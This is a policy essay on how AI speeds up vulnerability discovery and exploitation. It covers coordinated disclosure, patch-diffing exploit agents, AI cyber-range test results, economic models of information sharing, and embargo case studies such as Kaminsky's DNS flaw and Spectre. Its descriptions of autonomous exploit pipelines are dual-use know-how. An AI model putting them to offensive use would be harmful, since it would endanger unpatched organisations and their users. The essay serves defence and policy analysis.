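# Centralised coordination and decentralised disclosure in governing AI-enabled cybersecurity risk

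## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what AI has changed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another person's files or take over a machine. Almost every large program has some. For most of the history of computing, people have dealt with them piecemeal. Whoever found a flaw told the company or volunteers behind the program, who repaired it when they could. AI models now find flaws, and ways to abuse them, faster than people can make repairs. Governments and AI companies have responded with central bodies and schemes that collect findings, coordinate repairs or decide who may use the strongest models. Security specialists disagree about which of these jobs need a central body and which are better left to many independent finders and vendors. Much of the disagreement is about what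 happens to a flaw between its discovery and its repair.

### The life of a flaw

The finder of a software flaw may be an academic, a security company, an employee of the vendor (the company that makes the product), or a criminal or spy who does not intend to tell anyone. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix exists, usually because the vendor does not know of it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw.

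A finder who wants the flaw fixed usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the vendor privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. With an open-source program, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the report goes to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after the program and accepts changes to it. When many vendors' products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator, often a national agency, may pass the report to all of them and try to hold them to one publication date.

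Whoever receives the report triages it, which means checking whether it is real, whether it duplicates another report and how soon the flaw needs fixing. To check that the flaw is real, someone repeats the finder's steps to see whether the fault appears. A programmer then changes the code and tests that the change fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and the vendor releases the change as a patch. A notice published with the patch or soon after describes the flaw and gives its identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the programme that assigns standard names to publicly known flaws. Finally, the user, who may be a hospital's IT department or a person with a phone, has to install the patch.

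*Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, describes a case from August 2026 that went smoothly. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that one click could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. They had discovered an undocumented behaviour partly by repeatedly questioning Copilot about its own design. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE identifier and patched its servers on 18 August, the day Varonis published its findings. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Users did not have to install anything, because the faulty software ran on Microsoft's machines. Much other software runs on users' own machines, and problems often start after the fix is released because users still have to install it.

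### The gap between a fix and its installation

Anyone who can read code can use a patch to find the mistake it corrects. An attacker compares the old version with the new one and looks at the lines that changed. If the new version refuses any file name longer than 255 characters, the old version evidently accepted them, so the attacker sends a longer name to an unpatched copy and studies what breaks. Perhaps only the finder and the vendor knew of the flaw before the patch was published, but afterwards anyone who compares the two versions can attack every machine that still lacks the patch. Specialists call a flaw whose patch has been published an n-day.

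Users have reasons to delay patching. A patch can break something else, and Google Cloud describes a conflict between updating immediately and keeping versions a company already knows and trusts. Organisations have also put off upgrades and kept obsolete systems running to save money, according to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Many companies have patched monthly, but the law firm Ropes & Gray said in July 2026 that 30-day targets no longer work for exposed systems and that the most severe flaws call for repair within 24 hours.

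AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit a flaw once a patch is announced. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a tool called exploit_agent that Google's threat analysts found on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafts an exploit for the likely flaw and runs it, with no person involved. The server also held data from victims. Two months earlier, the same analysts had seen no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. They suspect that attackers may find it more efficient to point language models at patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch limits the code they have to search.

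The same article describes a case from late August 2026, when attackers were chaining two zero-day flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers and the firm Huntress had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign whose operators probably also used language models. The campaign went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one network the intruders gained control of the domain administrator's account within minutes, and a monthly patching cycle offers no protection against attacks that move this fast.

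Installing patches promptly still matters, since Horne's agency finds that even intruders with links to foreign states often come in through flaws that have a patch nobody has installed. Google Cloud, citing Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers strike on average a week before a patch exists. But a few zero-days that attackers used quietly for months would pull that mean far down, and it covers only flaws that somebody exploited.

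### What AI has changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the offensive skill of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

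The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before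 in its ranges.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with staff watching its alarms would be a harder target, but the test did not measure how much harder. The missing safeguards alone do not explain the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without them and never got through.

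Breaking into a network is also a different task from finding unknown flaws in software, since careless settings and stray passwords are often enough for an intruder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to the point. Its FrontierCyber test sets models to work on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top class, "elite". (The older model did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the labels are a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

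AISI has also estimated how fast AI's cyber capabilities are growing, by measuring the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated three months earlier. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

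All of these are tests. The best-documented case of real-world use comes from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which was investigating the theft of a company's source code. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) reports that Mandiant's system, a chain of AI agents, found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in that code in two days. The first agents work out what the program is for and who might attack it, and a consultant checks their account before the next stage. Other agents then list every point where outside input enters the program and gather the code relevant to each. Another group traces that input through the program and freely suggests possible flaws. Several more agents try to disprove each suggestion, and one weighs their verdicts. Finally, a human consultant tries to exploit each remaining flaw and discards those where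 the exploit fails.

Over ten months the system produced tens of thousands of findings. Twelve have CVE identifiers so far, and about a dozen more are going through disclosure. The gap is partly due to the fact that flaws in a company's private code do not normally get public identifiers. It also reflects the work that follows discovery, since someone has to confirm and repair each finding that reaches a vendor. Citing Mandiant's figures, *Policy Pulse* argued that organisations receiving reports now need systems comparable in scale to those finding the flaws, with automatic grouping of duplicates and enough staff to keep confirmed reports from becoming a new backlog.

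Horne said in November 2026 that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. His figures don't measure how serious the flaws were. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine. Ranking flaws one at a time is also risky, because minor flaws can be combined. Mythos Preview linked several in the Linux kernel into a route from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

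### Why the same ability serves both sides

Finding flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. The two are hard to separate because, as in Mandiant's last step, the consultant has to exploit a flaw to be sure it is real. Up to that point, a defender and an attacker do the same work with the same tools. In the case of the stolen code, they also had the same code to study. A model that refused to write exploits would hinder both the thief and the consultant.

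After that, an attacker needs only one route that works on one machine whose owner is slow to patch it, while a defender needs a correct patch and then needs thousands of strangers to install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Six weeks later, the NCSC said in its annual report that defenders would keep the structural advantage because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can define what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are consistent if Chismon was describing the present and the annual report was describing what defenders could achieve. The NCSC also said in the report that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment.

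The attacks recorded so far tend to support Chismon's view. In September and early November, British officials saw record levels of patching and no matching rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new. The attackers ran freely available hacking frameworks on cheap open models, or on access bought from illegal resellers, and targeted organisations that had neglected basic security measures. This first wave therefore seems to owe more to old flaws and missing patches than to new discoveries.

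That may not last, because the skill spreads to open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models (the most capable of their time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the shorter lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in capability, so those dates are only a rough guide to how long defenders might have.

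### Four things that "centralised" can mean

Proposals for handling all this often call for "centralised" coordination, and people use the word for at least four different arrangements.

- One catalogue: a single list gives each publicly known flaw one name, so that a vendor in Osaka and a hospital in Leeds can tell that they are discussing the same mistake.
- One pool of information: finders send their reports to the same place, perhaps including reports of flaws that have no fix yet.
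- One body that sets priorities: it tells vendors and maintainers, or asks them, which flaws to repair first.
- One body that controls access: it decides who may use a powerful model or see a dangerous finding, and when.

The risks depend on what is centralised. A thief gains little from breaking into a catalogue of flaws that are already public, but much more from stealing details of unfixed ones. A body that sets priorities can do much of its work without holding secret information, but if it ranks flaws badly, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. A body that controls access to a tool can keep it from attackers, but can also exclude capable defenders it does not know about.

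An arrangement can have some of these features without the others. The CVE programme provides a common catalogue but cannot order repairs. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, pools reports from many finders, prioritises them and passes them to those who can act. Pooling and prioritising reports does not require the power to decide who may use a model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic, a private company, controls that access and keeps no catalogue for everyone else.

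## When pooling information pays: the economic models

A central body is worth having only if people do something better with it than they would separately. Economists have worked out when that is likely in security, where one party's precautions often protect others who contributed nothing. Their models are about twenty years old and most have only two players, but they still help to distinguish jobs that sound alike. Finding a flaw, for example, takes only one capable person, but fixing it can depend on everybody, because one careless person can undo the work of all those who installed the fix.

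### How separate efforts combine

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models two parties who depend on the same system and whose efforts, x₁ and x₂, combine into an effective effort F. The probability P(F) that the system works rises with F, but at a decreasing rate. If a working system is worth v₁ to party 1 and each unit of effort costs it c₁, party 1 chooses x₁ to maximise P(F)·v₁ − c₁x₁, and party 2 chooses x₂ in the same way. The outcome depends on how the two efforts combine.

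| Case | Effective effort F | Who sets the level if each acts alone | Varian's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost; the other does nothing | A wall as strong as all the builders' work added together |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂) | The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost | A wall of uneven height, which attackers cross at its lowest point |
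| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂) | The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), and ten firms each value a secure system at 1 and pay 0.1 per unit of effort. In the total-effort case, a firm that considers only its own benefit stops when the system is 90% reliable, because another unit of effort would bring it less than 0.1. The other nine do nothing, since they already benefit from that reliability. Counting the benefit to all ten firms would justify raising reliability to 99%. The best-shot case gives the same result. Varian shows that adding users raises the amount of effort worth making but doesn't change the amount actually made.

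In the weakest-link case, the ten identical firms can reach the right level, 90%, without help. If effort instead costs one of them 0.5, perhaps because it is a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff, that firm stops at 50%. The other nine gain nothing from being safer than the hospital, so they stop there too, although 86% would be best for the group. Lowering the hospital's cost to 0.1 would raise all ten to 90%, whereas giving the same help to any other firm would achieve nothing.

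Discovery is close to the best-shot case, because one person who finds a flaw and reports it is enough. So is writing the patch for a shared piece of code. Both jobs attract too little effort because every company that uses an open-source library gains from a search of its code, and each would prefer that another company paid for it. Public money could help, but in Varian's total-effort case it first displaces private effort. Party 1's best response is x₁ = x̄₁ − x₂, where x̄₁ is what it would do alone and x₂ is what the other party does. If a government body contributes 20 units of searching, a company that would have done 50 cuts back to 30, and the total stays at 50. The total rises only once the government does more than the company would have done alone.

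In practice the loss should be smaller, because different searchers find different things. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 publicly catalogued flaws that AI had first found. The expected number found was 68 with one pass by each of the four leading models, and 65 with four passes by the best single model. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, while the four passes by the best model cost $128.

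The benefit of variety runs out quickly, though. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested how well eight AI agents find flaws in code changes. The top three together found about nine in ten, and all eight found only one more than the top four. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than one would expect if their errors were independent. This is a reason to use several kinds of finder, including people, and to be wary of any arrangement, central or not, in which everyone runs the same few models.

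Installing the fix is closer to the weakest-link case. An intruder needs only one unpatched server, so a company's network is about as safe as the last machine to get the update. The model fits less well between companies, since a clinic that patches late mostly harms itself unless its systems connect to other people's. An embargo fits the model better, because one recipient who leaks the information ends the secrecy for everyone.

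When security depends on the weakest link, pooling reports does little. Helping the slowest party or setting a common standard works better. Varian finds that where efforts add up, fining the party who can prevent failure most cheaply produces the right effort, but in the weakest-link case a court should set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Any common level of effort, from zero up to the slowest party's limit, is stable in this case because nobody gains by doing more than the rest. A published target, such as repairing the most severe flaws within 24 hours, also helps because each party then knows what to expect of the others.

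Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort subtracts from the defender's. The outcome then depends on how the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it stands to lose, compares with the attacker's cost relative to what it hopes to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to work as hard as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. An AI tool that halves both sides' costs does not change this comparison. A tool that cuts one side's costs more than the other's could reverse it, and a tool that one side gets first could reverse it at least for a while.

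### Why firms keep what they know to themselves

Even where pooling would help everyone, the members of a pool may not contribute. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each want to protect a set of confidential records. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and loses L₁ if someone breaches its records, which happens with probability P. It tries to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, P·L₁ + x₁. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns from that spending. In the simplest version, what Firm 2 learns from a dollar of spending, if shared, protects Firm 1 as well as a dollar of Firm 1's own spending, so P depends on x₁ + θ₂x₂.

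Suppose that each firm would spend $90,000 if it were alone, and that an outside body makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends $60,000 and receives the equivalent of $30,000 from the other, so both are as well protected as before for two thirds of the cost. But firm 1 can do better by sharing nothing. Firm 2 then goes back to spending $90,000, and if it still shares half, firm 1 receives the equivalent of $45,000 and needs to spend only $45,000 itself. Firm 2 has the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues find that when the firms choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

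The model behind this result favours sharing by assuming that it costs nothing, that no secrets leak, and that neither firm profits when the other is breached. Firms hold back only because a partner who receives help spends less on security and then has less to give in return. Legal concerns, embarrassment and competition would presumably make real firms even more reluctant to share.

Sharing does not necessarily make anyone safer either. In the simple version of the model, it saves money and leaves the level of protection unchanged. In the general version, protection can rise or fall, and Gordon and colleagues construct a case in which it falls. In that case, a firm facing a loss of 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses.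 Its customers may not be better off, because the calculation includes their losses only if the firm has to bear them.

They propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both behaved ideally. Each firm then cares about the other's breaches as much as its own, and if both behave ideally, the charges and payments cancel on average. The central body would have to verify every loss and understand how each member's spending affects that member's risk, and it is hard to see how any real body could. Gordon and colleagues noted that the American information-sharing centres of their day were voluntary and offered no reward for full reporting.

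Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful answer. In their model firms do share something voluntarily, and sharing by one firm encourages both sharing and investment by the other. The main difference is that they include customers. Two companies with competing products choose how much to invest in security (t) and what fraction of their information to share (s), and then set their prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

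t₁ − k·t₂ + d·t₂s₂ − g(s₁, s₂).

Customers like firm 1's own investment, but some of them leave if its rival invests more (k). Customers gain confidence in firm 1 when the rival shares useful information with it (d) and lose confidence if information that firm 1 has shared leaks (g).

Firm 1 benefits from helping its rival because a rival whose product has become more attractive raises its price, which allows firm 1 to raise its own. Sharing therefore softens price competition, and Gal-Or and Ghose find more sharing where the products are close substitutes and competition would otherwise be fiercest. Larger firms also share more. The result depends on d being positive, and if it is negative neither firm shares anything. Even when d is positive, the firms don't share everything, because leaks become too costly. Firms had some reason to worry about leaks. In January 2003 the security company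 NGSS broke with CERT, an American reporting centre, which it accused of passing NGSS's findings to third parties.

For software flaws, the hopeful model probably fits large vendors whose customers follow security news. It is a poor fit for the volunteers who maintain open-source programs, because they charge nothing and gain nothing when others raise their prices. The model also depends on customers knowing who shares information, which they often won't know if the pool is confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that a body aiming at the general welfare would have to offer firms stronger incentives than the market does.

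Both models concern knowledge that one firm can use in place of its own spending, such as warnings about an attacker's methods. A report of a flaw in a vendor's product differs because only the vendor can act on it, and the finder often gets money or credit for handing it over. Free-riding should therefore be a bigger problem for pools of threat information than for flaw reporting.

### How often two people find the same flaw

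How much a slow repair matters depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw in the meantime. This question grew out of doubts about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that patching had barely reduced the supply. If rediscovery is also rare, fixing a flaw does little good, because attackers probably would not have found it. The rediscovery rate also matters to governments that keep flaws for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, a US government review acting in good faith would seldom choose to disclose one.

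Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used private records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a group they call BUSBY, which finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws other people had since found and made public, and supposed that the owner removed those from its stock at regular intervals. The median share that others had found was 0.87% with removal every 90 days, 5.76% with yearly removal, and 40% over the full 14 years.

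The same report also supports a higher yearly figure than the 5.76% usually quoted. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years and judged that a constant rate of discovery fitted the data well. Together these imply that others find 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of the flaws in a year. The 5.76% is a shaky figure to rely on, because the two calculations use different subsets of the records and because it is a median, which gives little weight to the occasional year in which many flaws became public.

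Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often more than one party reported the same flaw before its fix came out. They studied 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that more than one party had reported 340 of them (12.7%). The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate rests on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

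An earlier version of the study, summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, had put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year. Herr and colleagues lowered it after checking Chrome's records by hand and finding that many "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. Their figure could still be too high, because some finders report under several names to collect extra rewards, or too low, because many projects never record the second report. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told them that other finders rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one grade lower, so a study of severe flaws probably understates the rate for flaws in general.

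The two teams' results conflict most over short periods. RAND put rediscovery at under 1% in 90 days, while Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones within three months. They also objected that RAND's data were few and secret, so nobody could check them. Part of the gap comes from what each team measured. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that one skilled and secretive group already holds, and such groups may look in different places with different methods. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people who report flaws find the same one. Neither team could detect flaws that two secretive groups both held and never disclosed, which an intelligence agency or a hospital would most like to know about.

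These numbers are out of date, since they describe people searching by hand or with fuzzers, programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since AI models began searching for flaws, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (November 2026) still lists the 2017 Harvard study among its references. The nearest recent evidence comes from benchmarks. In *HoF-Bench*, forty runs by all the models together rediscovered 84 of the 95 flaws, and the best model's finds cost about $2 each. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (May 2026) gave three publicly available models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

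These results can't be turned into a yearly rate, because the testers chose code they knew contained a flaw, whereas an attacker has to decide where to look among a vast number of programs. Some of the models' training data may also have included the published flaws. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a flaw is safe from rediscovery because it took an exceptional model to find it. AI agents tend to miss the same flaws, so they probably also tend to find the same ones, and I expect that a flaw found by AI is more likely to be rediscovered than the 2017 figures suggest.

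### The race between repair and rediscovery

Suppose attackers collectively find a given secret flaw at a constant rate h. The chance that they have found it within T days is then 1 − e^(−hT). The inputs that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured h for attackers.

With a 15% chance of discovery in a year, close to the 2017 estimates, h is about 0.00045 a day. If the vendor takes 90 days to fix the flaw, a common deadline for publication, attackers find it first about 4% of the time. If AI makes attackers ten times faster, that rises to about 33%, and bringing it back to 4% requires cutting the repair time tenfold, to 9 days.

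A central body between the finder and the vendor saves S days, perhaps by locating the right maintainer, merging duplicate reports or supplying a tested patch. It also adds D days while its staff check the report and pass it on. The flaw stays open for T − S + D days, so the centre lowers the risk only if S is greater than D. With the faster attackers, a centre that saves 30 of the 90 days and adds 10 lowers the chance of losing the race from 33% to 27%, while one that saves 10 and adds 30 raises it to 39%. With the slower attackers, the same two centres would produce chances of 3% and 5%, a much smaller difference.

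S varies greatly from flaw to flaw. A large vendor with a good security team gains almost nothing from a coordinator when the flaw is in its own product, so almost any delay the coordinator adds makes matters worse. For a flaw in a library that two hundred products contain, a coordinator might save months. This favours sending reports about widely used libraries through a coordinator and reports about such a vendor's own product straight to the vendor.

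D also depends on how busy the centre is. If it can check 100 reports a day and receives 110, then after 100 days it has a backlog of 1,000, and a new report waits ten days. The wait keeps growing until it exceeds the time the centre saves. Any risk of theft from the central store makes pooling harder to justify, since h(S − D) must then exceed roughly the added chance of a leak.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this calculation. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. For Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of the flaws after one month, 9.5% after three and 10.2% after a year. On these figures, cutting a repair from 90 days to 30 removes only about a quarter of the risk, and most of the benefit comes from fixing flaws within days. Some of this bunching is an artefact of reporting. People stop reporting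 a flaw once its patch is out, so a flaw fixed quickly can only have early duplicates. Whatever the true pattern, the centre still has to save more time than it adds, but the value of each day saved depends on when it falls.

The calculation also covers only the period before the patch appears, and the danger to the user increases after that. Suppose an unpatched machine faces a 5% chance of attack on each day after publication. Installing the patch one day late then adds as much risk as about 115 days of secrecy with the slower attackers, or about 12 with the faster ones, even if anyone who found the secret flaw would have used it against that machine. Automatic updates and practical help for the organisations that are slowest to patch can shorten this delay, but collecting reports in one place does not.

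## Disclosure without a centre

The 90-day deadline in these calculations is a custom that finders set for themselves, as part of a way of handling flaws that needs no central body. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, ideally including a short program that triggers it and the date the finder means to publish. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the finder publishes the technical details then or a few weeks later. If no fix is out by that date, the finder publishes anyway. Nobody in this arrangement can order a vendor to fix a flaw, so the finder relies on the threat of publication.

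Governments largely accept this. In July 2026 two American agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defence), issued guidance with Japanese and Dutch security centres (NSA, 2026). They advise every supplier to publish a disclosure policy and work openly with researchers. An intermediary, such as a national response team, can supplement a supplier's own programme or replace it.

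### Why finders set deadlines

In the 1990s many members of the Bugtraq mailing list practised full disclosure, which meant telling everyone about a flaw at once, sometimes with an exploit attached. They complained that vendors ignored private reports and that CERT, the American reporting centre, kept quiet until a vendor had acted. Microsoft and others objected that full disclosure armed attackers before users had any defence, and wanted publication to wait for the vendor's fix. In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise, a 45-day deadline for publication.

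For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable for fixing flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products. The team now gives vendors 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch first. It can extend the deadline by up to 14 days if the vendor will have a fix ready by then. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and if the vendor declines to fix it, the team publishes without waiting.

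The economic case for deadlines comes from Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model a planner chooses the day T on which a flaw becomes public, and the vendor then chooses the day τ on which it releases a patch. In simplified form, the vendor minimises

C(τ) + λ·L(τ, T),

where C is the cost of having a patch ready by day τ, L is the customers' losses and λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears. Working faster costs more. Because λ is usually less than one, the vendor patches later than would be best for everyone together, and the planner can hurry it by bringing T forward.

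Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is inversely proportional to τ, losses build up at a steady daily rate, and the vendor bears a quarter of them. If patching on day 45 is best for everyone combined, a vendor under no pressure patches on day 90. A 45-day deadline brings the patch forward to day 45 only if publication makes the flaw at least four times as dangerous per day. If publication merely doubles the danger, the vendor patches on day 64, leaving its customers exposed to a publicly known flaw for 19 days. The planner would then do better to set the deadline at 64 days.

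Arora and colleagues also find that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. But the vendor in their model can always patch faster by hiring or by moving programmers from other work, which a volunteer with a full inbox often can't do. When the patch time τ can't be shortened, a shorter deadline only increases how long users are exposed.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, tested the effect on real vendors using records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. Publishing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If an unpublished flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, a published one would have about a 2.5% chance, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Open-source vendors released patches faster than others, and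 vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. The published flaws were not chosen at random, so differences between flaws could explain some of the effect. The data are also old.

More recently, between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero reported (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its updates. These are good results, but many of the reports went to companies like Apple that have paid security staff. The team also understands that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without a deadline. If so, part of the gain comes from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

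Publishing an unfixed flaw risks helping attackers. Project Zero argues that it usually discloses only one of the several flaws an attack would need, and that anyone able to supply the rest could have attacked without its report. Language models weaken this argument because they provide skill that used to be scarce. When PaperCut's flaws became public in August 2026, researchers using language models had working exploits within a day.

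Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. Willis (2025) explains that the change is meant to reduce delays further up the supply chain. A chip maker may finish a fix that phone makers then take months to build into their own updates, and early notice lets the phone makers ask for it. The notice contains no technical details, so an attacker learns little beyond which product is worth searching. In November 2026, for example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October and due for publication on 28 January, and gave the product only as "macOS Frameworks".

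Many vendors also pay for valid reports. These bug bounties, which companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd often administer, give a finder a reason to go to the vendor instead of selling the flaw to someone who will use it. They also attract people who will send in anything that might earn money, and AI has made such reports very easy to produce.

### One flaw, many vendors

When many vendors' products share a flaw, whoever finds it has to set up a temporary centre to coordinate disclosure. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a way to corrupt the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A server looking up an address accepted the first reply that carried the right 16-bit number, so each guess by a forger had a one in 65,536 chance of success. A forger who failed had previously had to wait for another opportunity, but Kaminsky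 found that an attacker could keep guessing without a pause by asking for one invented name after another in the same domain. The weakness was in the protocol, so most vendors' DNS software had it.

Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March and agreed that servers should send each query from a port chosen at random from tens of thousands, so that a forger would have to guess the port as well. The major vendors released their patches together on 8 July without explaining the flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until his talk in early August, because most operators of DNS servers had had no warning and needed time to install the patch. Thirteen days later, on 21 July, the researcher Thomas Dullien guessed the method in public, and the security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, posted a confirmation by mistake. Exploits appeared within days.

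Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how processors run instructions ahead of time, let one program read another's data. Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google extended its disclosure deadline, as it has done for only ten of 2,103 flaws, and the flaws stayed secret for 216 days. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and leading Linux developers prepared fixes for publication on 9 January 2018. But Linux programmers work in public, and outsiders began to ask why they were rushing such a drastic change to how the system handles memory. The news site The Register published an outline on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day. Smaller cloud providers, the OpenBSD project and the American government's cyber response team had heard nothing in advance, although, according to press reports, Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo.

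Project Zero now declines by default to share its reports with third parties. It has found that embargo groups leak, slow down patches and have inconsistent rules about whom to include. Secrecy also gets harder as a group grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, a group of 16 will leak about 15% of the time and a group of 100 about 63%. With both the DNS and processor flaws, outsiders could also reason backwards from the fix, which had to be visible before users could benefit from it. Language models can now do much of that reasoning, so I expect such secrets to last days rather than the weeks they once lasted.

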